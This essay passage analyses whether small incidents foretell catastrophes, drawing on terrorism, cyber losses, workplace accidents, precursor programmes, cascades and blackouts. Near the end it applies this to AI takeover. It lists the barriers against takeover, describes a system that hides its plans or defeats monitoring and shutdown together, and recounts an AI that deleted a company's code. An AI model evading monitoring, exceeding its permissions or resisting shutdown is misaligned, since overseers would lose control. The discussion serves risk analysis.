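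Terrorism has the closest parallel to the gap view, because terrorists hide their plans from people who would stop them. They could wait and prepare something larger, yet small attacks are common. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed an explanation in which a longer plot can kill many more people but is also more likely to be discovered. In a simple version, the potential death toll grows at a rate $k$, police uncover plots at a rate $h$, and groups lose patience and strike at a rate $s$. The sizes of the attacks that take place then follow a power law with

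$$\mu = \frac{h + s}{k}.$$

This result depends on some groups striking early. If every group waited until it could kill a million people, there would be foiled plots but no small attacks, and the first successful attack would be a catastrophe. When many groups differ in skill and patience, secrecy and planning don't by themselves create a gap between small attacks and catastrophic ones. AI systems from competing developers might also differ in these ways, but thousands of copies of one system might all be equally patient.

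## Whether small cyber losses predict the largest

Cyber losses are a closer comparison for AI than wars or epidemics. They happen in software, and thousands of organisations may depend on the same product, so one flaw can harm them all. Attackers search for weaknesses and adapt to new defences, and the damage can spread worldwide within hours. Insurers also have claims records for thousands of these losses. The comparison is weakest for the gap view, because the software in past cyberattacks had no goals of its own.

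### Two early answers from data breaches

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, examined 956 data breaches, mostly American, from 2000 to November 2008. They measured the size of each breach by the number of personal records lost. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with exponent $\mu = 0.7 \pm 0.1$. The rate of breaches rose sharply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportion of large ones hardly changed. The distribution of sizes also looked the same for businesses, universities, governments and medical institutions.

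They explained the exponent by the sizes of the organisations. The number of organisations with at least $S$ employees falls roughly as $1/S$, and the largest breaches grow as about $S^{1.3}$. A breach of $V$ records therefore needs an organisation of size $V^{1/1.3}$ or more. If a breached organisation is about as likely to lose many records as few, then

$$P(V) \propto \frac{1}{V^{1/1.3}} \approx V^{-0.77},$$

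which is close to the measured curve. On this account, the severity of a breach depends mainly on how much the organisation had to lose. That resembles the argument that AI failures will come in many sizes because the stakes differ between deployments.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 American breaches made public between 2005 and 2015 and got a different answer. They tried more than 20 distributions, including the power law, and only the lognormal passed their test ($p = 0.21$). They also found that breaches had not become larger or more frequent over the decade, and that heavy tails could explain why the problem seemed to be getting worse.

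The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maillart and Sornette fitted only the large breaches, while Edwards and colleagues fitted all of them, and a curve that bends among small events can still be nearly straight among large ones. In the later study, the largest breaches also departed from the lognormal, so its good fit to the other 2,000 or so gives little reassurance about catastrophic ones.

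### From kittens to catastrophes

Insurers worry most about a single event that hits many companies at once, and too few of these have been catastrophic for anyone to fit a reliable curve. Henderson and colleagues, whose exponent of 0.74 appears in several calculations above, tried to make up for this shortage by studying smaller events of the same kind. They call an event with several victim organisations a "cyber cat" if it costs at least \$1 billion and a "cyber kitten" if it costs less.

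Their data came from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini model to separate one-off losses from those with a common cause, and to label the event behind each group. After they dropped events with only one victim, over 150 remained, linked to more than 5,000 claims. They then checked 300 claims of each type by hand and found four errors, all among claims Gemini had assigned to a shared event.

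The claims didn't show the full economic loss, because a policy pays nothing below its deductible or above its limit, and the insurer may have entered only a placeholder amount for claims that were still open. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured the size of an incident by the number of organisations that filed a claim, and gave each claim more weight in years with fewer claims.

Victim counts roughly track losses. The four known catastrophes in the period were all among the ten largest events by weighted victims. The largest was the 2023 attack through MOVEit, a file-transfer product, but the breach of the software supplier CDK Global, which cost about \$1 billion, ranked only seventh. The top ten shows that bigger events tend to cost more, but extrapolating in dollars also requires knowing how much more. If cost grew as the 0.8th power of the victim count, $\mu$ for cost would be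 0.93, and an event that cost a hundred times as much would be about 71 times rarer. If cost grew as the 1.2th power, $\mu$ would be 0.62, and such an event would be about 17 times rarer.

Henderson and colleagues used the fitting procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman and found a power law plausible ($p = 0.524$). When they resampled the events 10,000 times, a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were not significant. They kept the pure power law because they wanted an upper bound on losses. The pure power law is the most pessimistic of the three curves, but it is not an upper bound if the threshold view is right.

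### How far the forecast can be trusted

For each resampled set of events, Henderson and colleagues calculated how many years should pass, on average, between events of a given size. The last column of the table extends their single best fit, $\mu = 0.74$, from the same starting point of 4.2 years.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) | From $\mu = 0.74$ alone (years) |
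|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 40.2 | 23 |
| 100 | 205.9 | 621.0 | 127 |
| 250 | 474.1 | 1,904.4 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 906.1 | 4,486.4 | 697 |

The figures for the 1,000-fold event look like a mistake. An average of power laws can only get steeper as size grows, so the values for the 100-fold and 250-fold events imply at least 1,670 years for the 1,000-fold event. The printed values would fit an event about 500 times the size of MOVEit.

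A return period can't be negative, so a standard deviation three times the average means that a few of the fits gave extremely long return periods and pulled the average up. The average return period therefore makes the danger look smaller than it is. If two equally believable fits give return periods of 10 and 402 years, the average is 206 years, which implies a chance of about 0.5% a year. But the annual chances from the two fits are 10% and 0.25%, which average about 5%. An insurer estimating next year's risk needs this average chance, which Henderson and colleagues don't report. Their fits may differ less than these two, but the error would be in the same direction.

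### The check against history

Henderson and colleagues compared their forecast with a catalogue of 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, from *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026). The catalogue draws on public estimates and includes events with many victims that cost at least \$800 million in 2025 dollars. The forecast predicts an event at least ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years. Johansmeyer puts MOVEit at \$1 billion, and Henderson and colleagues count nine events in 28 years that cost at least ten times as much, though Johansmeyer's table of losses in 2025 dollars has ten. If such events came once in 28 years on average, the chance of nine or more in that time would be about one in 900,000.

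Their explanation is that the early internet was unusual. They point out that 82% of the catalogue's losses came from 1998 to 2004, and that only three events since then were ten times MOVEit's size. They add that victim counts match costs imperfectly. When they compare events with the \$1.7 billion cost of CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 instead, only one since 2005 was ten times larger.

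The explanation fits the catalogue, but it weakens the forecast. A return period of 28 years implies about an even chance of at least one such event between 2005 and 2025, and about a 4% chance of three or more. So the fit is believable for the later period if the larger yardstick is right. But between 1998 and 2004, events of \$10 billion or more came about once a year. A curve fitted to five years of claims could not have predicted the steep fall over the next few years, and it couldn't predict a rise either, for example if AI made attacks much cheaper.

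Applying the maximum-likelihood formula to the catalogue's 24 losses, with \$800 million as the cutoff, gives an exponent of $\mu = 0.50 \pm 0.10$. The ten events since 2005 give $0.68 \pm 0.22$, close to the 0.74 from the claims. This gives some support to the idea that small and large losses lie on one curve, though ten events are too few to distinguish 0.74 from 0.5. An event a hundred times larger is 30 times rarer if the exponent is 0.74, but only 10 times rarer if it is 0.5.

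These findings depend on the quality of the catalogue, and Johansmeyer acknowledges its weaknesses. Many of his estimates come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses. For eight events, his only source was Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. He calls his figure for the earliest event, a 1998 virus named Chernobyl, "loosely ring-fenced guesswork." If the early estimates are inflated, the conflict with the forecast is smaller than it appears.

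The estimate of MOVEit's cost matters most, because every larger event is measured as a multiple of it. Published estimates ran as high as \$15.8 billion. Johansmeyer chose \$1 billion, partly because of private conversations with insurance executives, as he explains in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. Henderson and colleagues round up to \$2 billion, so their hundredfold event costs \$200 billion. At \$15.8 billion, the catalogue would contain no event ten times as costly as MOVEit and the conflict would disappear, but the hundredfold event would cost nearly \$1.6 trillion.

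Some scenarios involve losses on that scale. Johansmeyer cites one from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which an attack on the financial system costs the world \$3.5 trillion over five years. He doubts such figures because so little data supports them. If the MOVEit loss is taken as \$2 billion, a \$3.5 trillion loss would occur about once in 1,050 years with an exponent of 0.74, but about once in 175 years with an exponent of 0.5.

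### Who benefits from a reassuring answer

Henderson and colleagues conclude that the worst cyber losses would be "catastrophic, but not extraordinary" compared with other losses insurers cover. They note that five natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than \$100 billion each. If insurers accepted this conclusion, they would probably be willing to take on more cyber risk.

The paper doesn't list its authors' affiliations, but at least one of them appears to have a commercial interest in the answer. One author, John Wingate, shares his name with the chief technology officer of Envelop Risk, and Simon Welton and David Ross, who are thanked in the paper, share theirs with two other executives there. Envelop Risk specialises in reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and its *Envelop Capital Markets* offers investors "attractive, profitable portfolios of cyber risk."

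A firm like this gains if investors find the risk acceptable, but it would also lose money if it underestimated the tail. Its financial interest is therefore more a reason to want an independent check than to dismiss the result. Johansmeyer's catalogue is only partly independent, since Henderson and colleagues thank him for guidance that "substantially refined the key story." They do invite other insurers to repeat the analysis on their own claims.

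They also say their forecast may be too pessimistic, because people may respond more strongly to larger events, which would make the largest losses rarer than predicted. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies that had not yet been hit began switching off their computers by hand as the news spread. For AI, this response would limit losses only while people could still switch the systems off.

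### What carries over to AI

AI analysts could most usefully copy how Henderson and colleagues chose their events. They left out every loss with a single victim, even though some of these cost more than many kittens (the small events they kept), because a breach at one hotel chain can't grow into a failure at thousands of companies. Each kitten had a common cause that reached many organisations, which is also what makes the large events large.

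An AI version would start with cases in which one faulty model or update harmed several of the companies that used it, and count the companies harmed in each. It would leave out most deepfakes and chatbot errors. The resulting curve might give a reasonable estimate of how often a shared model will cause a failure ten times larger than any so far. The cyber results suggest the estimate for a failure a hundred times larger could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, even with data from thousands of claims. The curve would give no estimate for the kind of takeover the gap view describes.

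## Whether frequent minor accidents foretell major ones

A severity curve can show how often large accidents happen, but not whether small ones come first and give warning. Specialists in workplace safety have argued about this since 1931, when H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the ratio that safety managers call the *accident triangle*. He estimated that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury.

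Many managers took this to mean that a company that prevents minor injuries will also prevent deaths. *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) separates two claims in the triangle: a descriptive claim that more serious injuries are rarer, and a predictive claim that cutting minor injuries will cut serious ones in proportion. The descriptive claim is true of most accident records, but it doesn't show whether a serious accident is coming. A company could judge its risk of a disaster by counting minor injuries only if something like the predictive claim were true.

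### Where the ratios came from

*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) reports that attempts to find the research behind Heinrich's ratio failed, so nobody can check it. Even a co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had only the earlier editions to work from. Accounts of the ratio often mention 75,000 accident records, but Heinrich used those to support a different claim, that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents. His first three editions mention only an "absorbing study" as the basis for the ratio. The fourth, published 28 years after the first, mentions over 5,000 cases. By his own ratio, more than 4,500 of these would have injured nobody, and Manuele doubts that anyone kept files on so many accidents without injuries.

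Heinrich also changed what the ratio meant. In the first edition, the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". In the second they are of the same kind, and in the third they also involve the same person, though he mentioned no new data. Manuele points out that on this reading, a builder who falls through a hole on the tenth floor has a ten in eleven chance of no injury. Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official as a "major injury", so few of his major injuries were deaths.

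Frank Bird, a safety director at an American steel company, produced two later versions. According to a tribute by his colleagues Germain and Clark (2007), he first studied 90,000 incidents at the company and found 100 minor injuries and 500 cases of property damage for each disabling injury. He then moved to an insurer and analysed 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies. This gave his best-known ratio of 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Mississippi State University Extension notes that he drew on interviews as well as accident data.

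Bird's two studies differ tenfold in the number of minor injuries per serious one. Some of the difference may come from different definitions, but the ratio also depends on the hazard. A 1991 study found only about 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death in confined spaces.

When a ratio of minor to major accidents pools different hazards, the minor accidents may come mostly from one hazard and the major ones from another, which undermines the claim that frequent minor accidents predict major ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 strains and small cuts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, and 20 accidents with heavy machinery, each with a 1 in 20 chance. It should expect 1.1 deaths a year. Halving the strains and cuts would reduce its accidents by 49% but its expected deaths by less than 5%.

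### Whether minor injuries predict deaths

American trends look much like this example. Manuele cites insurance data in which compensation claims worth less than \$2,000 fell the most between 1999 and 2003. Claims of \$10,000 to \$50,000 fell about a third as much, and larger ones about a fifth as much. In *Safety in the Boardroom*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2025) wrote that the rate of recordable injuries, which employers must log, had declined while the death rate had hardly changed for over a decade. They also cite research covering more than 3.2 trillion hours of work, which found that the recordable injury rate does not predict deaths.

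Part of this divergence could come from reporting, because deaths are much harder to hide than injuries. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell say that over 20% of recordable injuries go unreported, and that some workers avoid medical attention to avoid spoiling the company's figures. If managers put more weight on those figures over time, reported injuries would fall even if real ones did not.

A study of individual workplaces found more mixed results. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each extra incident multiplied the odds of a mine having at least one death in a year, which happened 668 times.

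| Incident in the previous year | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing more than first aid, no lost days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the effect in the first column comes from mine size, because mines where people work more hours have more incidents of every kind. After allowing for hours worked, Yorio and Moore found that disabling injuries and near misses still predicted deaths, but they could not detect any such link for the ordinary injuries in the middle of the triangle.

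The causes of these incidents suggest why. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the same data, lists roof falls as 73% of the near misses and failures of hoisting equipment as another 14%, and either could easily kill someone. Handling materials and using hand tools caused over half of the injuries without lost days, but neither is among the ten main causes of death. Disabling injuries fit this explanation less well, since handling materials caused 46% of them.

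The type of mine may also explain the near-miss result. Only underground mines have roofs that can fall, and 46% of the mines in the sample were sand and gravel operations. The model did not adjust for this, so a reported roof fall may only have identified a more dangerous kind of workplace. Moore and colleagues expect that reducing minor incidents would prevent some deaths, perhaps by improving a mine's safety culture, but they can't say how many. Their data show that some mines have more minor incidents and more deaths, which is limited evidence about whether reducing the incidents would prevent deaths.

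*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024) compares the causes of 38 construction incidents in North America. Thirteen caused death or grave injury, 13 caused minor injuries, and 12 were near misses that could have been deadly. Safety experts who didn't know the outcomes judged whether each of seven factors was present. *Direct controls*, safeguards that work even when someone makes a mistake, were missing or inadequate in all 13 serious cases but only one of the minor ones. The work plan was missing or ignored in 92% of serious cases and 23% of minor ones. Workers had grown too comfortable with the risk about equally often in both groups. The near misses did not differ significantly from the serious cases on any factor.

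The study's definitions produce some of this pattern. An incident counted as a potentially deadly near miss only if it involved more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres, and had no direct control, so the near misses had to match the serious cases on that factor. The minor injuries all involved less than 500 joules, so the study compared different hazards rather than lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same one.

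Comparing accidents within one hazard leads to a different conclusion. *The Things That Hurt People* describes work by Bellamy (2015) on Dutch accidents, in which every cause of the fatal accidents also appeared in non-fatal accidents of the same type, though in different proportions. For example, ventilation had failed in 36% of fatal explosions and 13% of non-fatal ones. A small explosion can therefore reveal a good deal about the causes of a large one, even if unrelated minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, do not.

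### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit used to make petrol. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid while its level gauge gave a false reading and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid escaped through relief valves into an old vent stack that opened into the air, and erupted from the top. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All of the dead were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

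The refinery's rate of personal injuries had been well below the industry average. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers had relied on this rate as a sign of safety, though it was a misleading guide to the risk of fires and explosions. Measures that reduce injuries, such as gloves, handrails and careful lifting, don't stop a tower from overfilling.

Belief in the triangle can make this mistake harder to correct. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former safety director at General Motors said that he and his colleagues noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He said the triangle was "a huge barrier" when they took this to senior management.

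The explosion at Texas City did have precursors, however. The investigators counted eight serious incidents involving the same vent stack between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, flammable vapour gathered at or near the ground but didn't ignite. Operators had also run the tower with too much liquid during most startups in the previous five years. Since these events injured few people or none, they had little effect on the figure that managers watched. They are easier to identify now than they would have been before the explosion, because a refinery has many small leaks and most aren't followed by a major accident.

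### Precursors in nuclear power and aviation

The nuclear industry missed an even closer precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water. The core survived because the reactor was at only 9% of full power and operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel, but the warning did not reach operators at other plants. In March 1979, the corresponding valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which was running at nearly full power. Operators made the same mistake, the valve stayed open for over two hours, and about half of the core melted.

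That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. Analysts take a real event and treat everything that failed in it as failed. They then use a model of the plant to work out how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. In the simplest case, where the remaining safeguards fail independently, the chance of core damage is

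$$C = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_r,$$

where $r$ safeguards remain and $q_i$ is the chance that the $i$-th fails when needed. The commission counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in a thousand. For a fault that lasts for months, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage over that time.

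In another event at Davis-Besse, in 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was injured, but the commission estimated that the hole had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

Such estimates depend on the model of the plant. They may be too low, since engineers' models implied far fewer large nuclear losses than occurred. They are still useful for ranking events, as long as the model doesn't leave out a way for several safeguards to fail together.

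Aviation relies more on accounts from the people involved. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

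The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings more widely. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a body other than the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration had NASA run it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. This encourages people to report, but it also makes the number of reports a poor measure of danger, since more reports may just mean that pilots trust the system more. A single report can still be valuable if it describes how a crew nearly hit a mountain.

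### When a small event is a warning

These cases support the rule that a small event warns of a large one when it removes some of the barriers against the large one. The United crew's mistake removed a barrier that the TWA crew also depended on. A back strain at a refinery removes none of the barriers against an explosion. Manuele rejects the triangle, but he similarly thinks frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy.

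The rule also explains why counting events can mislead. Suppose a plant has four independent barriers against disaster, each of which fails one time in ten. If an event removes one barrier, the chance that the other three fail is 1 in 1,000. If it removes three, the chance that the last one fails is 1 in 10.

| Year | Events that remove one barrier | Events that remove three | Total events | Expected disasters |
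|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Second | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.11 |

The number of events falls by 78%, but the danger more than doubles. A manager who only counted events would probably think safety had improved, and would need to trace how far each event went to notice the increased danger.

A rough list of barriers against an AI takeover might have four entries: the system respects the limits its operators set, its permissions keep it from doing serious damage, monitoring catches misbehaviour, and people can shut the system down. Wei and Heim mention two incidents that look very different when checked against this list.

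In one case, criminals used AI to carry out a \$25.6 million financial scam. The AI did what its users wanted, and the scam didn't depend on any of the four barriers failing. It is a warning of larger frauds, which would have to get past the same identity and payment checks, but despite its cost it is almost no evidence about takeover.

In the other case, an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Its permissions had failed to prevent serious damage. The first barrier may have failed too, depending on whether the system misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. Investigators would need a record of its actions to find out. A takeover would require at least one of the same failures, though this system would still have had to evade monitoring and shutdown. The incident would have been just as strong a warning if a complete backup had made the loss trivial.

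The chances that the remaining barriers fail shouldn't be multiplied here, because the failures may not be independent. Unlike a reactor, an AI system attempting to take over would try to defeat its safeguards, getting past monitoring and shutdown together. On the gap view, there would be no small events to trace, so developers would have to look for weak barriers themselves. For example, they could pay a team to try to get forbidden actions past the monitoring, and record how far each attempt gets.

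## Whether failures cascade through coupled automated systems

Safeguards can also fail together when the failure of one overloads the next. A *cascade* is a failure that causes further failures in connected parts of a system, such as a power grid, a financial market or a team of AI agents. Cascades matter to the one-process view because a single mechanism can produce harm of every size, from minor incidents to disasters. A small change in one parameter can also make the same mechanism produce the break expected under the threshold view.

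### How one number shapes the curve

In the simplest model, a *branching process*, each failure causes $R$ further failures on average, and each of those can cause more. As long as $R$ is below 1, the average total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

The average is therefore 2 failures at $R = 0.5$, 10 at $R = 0.9$ and 100 at $R = 0.99$, but individual cascades vary widely. The table shows the share of cascades that reach a given size in a very large network, assuming the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent random events).

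| $R$ | 10 or more failures | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | effectively none | effectively none | effectively none |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.7% | 0.001% | effectively none |
| 0.99 | 25% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 26% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 19% | 18% | 18% |

At $R = 1$, the *critical point*, the curve is a power law with $\mu = 0.5$, so a cascade ten times larger is only about three times rarer. Below 1, the curve is a power law with a cutoff, which moves to larger sizes as $R$ approaches 1. Above 1, some cascades die out early and the rest continue until the network runs short of working parts. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, describe a "huge gap" between the two groups. The gap appears even though nothing in the model plans or waits, so a gap in a severity curve isn't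 proof of a treacherous turn.

An analyst can learn little about $R$ from the sizes of small cascades. When $R$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of cascades with ten or more failures goes from 19% to 25%, a change an analyst could easily overlook, but cascades of 1,000 or more become about 1,700 times more common. An analyst who knows which failures caused which can estimate $R$ much better by calculating the share of all failures that were caused by other failures. At $R = 0.9$, a record of 1,000 cascades would give $R$ to within about 0.01.

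### Systems that drive themselves to the critical point

It would be a strange coincidence if many real systems had $R$ close to 1. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld offered an explanation, using a model of a sandpile. Grains land one at a time on random squares of a grid. A square that reaches four grains topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours, and grains that leave the grid are lost. A grain landing on the middle square of the first grid below produces the second grid.

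$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3&1\\3&3&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\1&2&3\\2&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The middle square topples, which brings the squares above it and to its left up to four grains each. They topple and bring the top left corner to four. The avalanche ends after four topplings, with four grains lost over the edge. If the grain had landed in the bottom right corner instead, it would have caused one toppling, and on five of the other squares it would have caused none. The avalanche also left some other squares closer to toppling, so a grain in the bottom right corner would now cause four topplings instead of one.

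While the sandpile is low, grains rarely topple and the pile grows. Once it is steep, avalanches carry grains off the edge. The pile stops growing when grains fall off as fast as they are added, on average, and on a large grid its avalanches then come in all sizes. *Self-organized criticality* is a system's tendency to reach the critical point without anyone tuning it.

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) applies the idea to power grids. Demand for electricity grew by about 2% a year, which used up spare capacity and made failures more likely to spread. After a blackout, engineers strengthened the lines involved, which reduced that risk. In a simulated grid with both effects, average line loading settled at about 70% of capacity, and blackout sizes followed a power law over much of their range. AI companies could create a similar balance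 if they gave agents more work and wider permissions while incidents were rare, and tightened controls only after a serious one.

### Power laws from good design

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, give a rival explanation, in which careful design produces the power law. In their example, sparks are common in some parts of a forest and rare in others. To save the most timber, a planter puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common, so fires there stay small. The planter leaves large unbroken blocks where sparks are rare, so an occasional spark there burns a huge area.

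To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are two regions, with 99% of sparks landing in one and 1% in the other, and the size of a fire is inversely proportional to the amount of firebreak in its region. The table compares three ways to divide the same total amount of firebreak between the regions.

| The planter's aim | Fire where sparks are common | Fire where sparks are rare | Average loss | Average loss if sparks become equally common |
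|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both regions equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise the average loss | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Minimise the average squared loss | 0.61 | 2.8 | 0.63 | 1.7 |

Minimising the average loss reduces it by 40% but makes the rare fire 5.5 times larger. With many regions, the same rule means that fires ten times larger start where sparks are 100 times rarer. The third planter gives extra weight to large fires, which halves the worst one but raises the average loss by 5%. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* similarly finds that, in the full model, risk-averse design breaks the power law and makes disasters much less frequent.

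The two explanations predict similar curves but differ on what causes large failures. In a sandpile, large and small avalanches start with the same kind of grain, whereas in an optimized system, large failures start in places or ways that the designers thought unlikely. An optimized system is also fragile when the hazards change, as the last column shows. When sparks were spread evenly over Carlson and Doyle's forest instead of in the pattern it was designed for, large fires became more common than small ones. The pattern of sparks made no difference in the random forest they used for comparison.

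If AI systems resemble the optimized forest, small failures and catastrophe could lie on the same curve but have different causes. Developers would fix the failures that often appear in testing or use, and the remaining danger would come from situations they rarely tested. The curve alone wouldn't distinguish this from self-organized criticality, so investigators would have to compare the causes of large and small incidents.

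### Blackouts

Power grids provide the best long record of cascades in an engineered system. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, David Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed blackouts reported between 1984 and 2006, and fitted power laws with the procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Mark Newman.

| Grid | $\mu$ for power lost | $\mu$ for customers cut off |
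|---|---|---|
| All of North America | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| Western | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.11 |
| Eastern | 0.82 ± 0.06 (poor fit) | 0.84 ± 0.07 |

With these exponents, a blackout ten times as large is about a tenth as frequent. The western grid had a blackout of more than 10,000 megawatts about once every 11 years. If cost rises with the megawatts lost raised to the power of 1.5, which Carreras and colleagues consider the best available guess, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts account for about 12 times as much expected cost as those between 100 and 1,000. If cost is proportional to the megawatts lost, they account for a little under three times as much.

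There is much less agreement about why the tail is heavy. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality*, found that blackout data looked much like data from a sandpile. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, disputed this, partly because the times between blackouts didn't follow the expected exponential distribution. The 2016 analysis replied that the timing fits random triggers whose rate changes slowly, and that the timing of triggers doesn't show whether the grid itself is critical. This seems right, since a sandpile can be critical whether grains land on it regularly or irregularly.

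A bigger problem for the simplest version of the theory is that a branching process at the critical point gives $\mu = 0.5$, well below the values in the table. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) takes this as evidence against branching models and proposes that blackout sizes inherit their power law from the sizes of cities. Branching models count failed components rather than megawatts, so the exponents could differ, but turning 0.5 into 1 would require power lost to grow only as the square root of the number of failures.

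A heavy tail doesn't require a cascade. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied failures of individual components in Europe and North America, excluding blackouts. The energy made unavailable by generator failures followed power laws with $\mu$ between 0.34 and 1.01, much like blackouts. They found signs of self-organized criticality in the timing of outages, but thought that highly optimized tolerance might better explain their duration, because operators concentrate repair resources where they expect to need them most. So even with decades of data on a well-understood system, researchers can't identify the mechanism from the distribution.

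### The flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage

Automated trading produced a much faster cascade on 6 May 2010. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about \$4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The program matched its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders accounted for about half of the trading volume but added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The futures lost more than 5% in under five minutes, and the Dow Jones index was briefly down nearly 1,000 points on the day.

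An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Share indexes recovered most of the sudden fall within about half an hour. The cause of the crash is still disputed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

Kornbluth and colleagues' simulations of power grids suggest why such a short pause can help. In a model of the western American grid, they compared two rules for what happens when several lines are overloaded. When all the overloaded lines failed at once, a typical large blackout took out about 40% of the grid's lines. When only the most overloaded line failed, and the current redistributed before the next failure, it took out 6%. Automated systems that all react at the same instant are closer to the first rule.

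The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was mostly the result of a single shared fault rather than a cascade. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had crashed, so $R$ between computers was about zero and the size of the outage depended on how many machines had the update. Knock-on failures came afterwards, for example when Delta Air Lines struggled to reassign its crews and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

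Highly optimized tolerance fits this case better than the sandpile model does. Companies had installed the software to stop attacks, and it crashed their systems. Carlson and Doyle had already noted that computer networks cope well with the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could cause the same kind of outage. Limiting how agents communicate wouldn't help much, but releasing the update to a few customers first would.

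### Errors that spread among AI agents

Companies increasingly connect AI agents so that one works from another's output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that this makes cascading failures more likely, because an agent typically accepts a flawed result that a human colleague might question. The argument is based on how language models behave and doesn't include measurements of how far errors spread.

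*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in chains of three agents, where each agent passed its answer to the next. A score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, so later agents removed more errors than they added, although each handover also slightly reduced factual consistency and quality.

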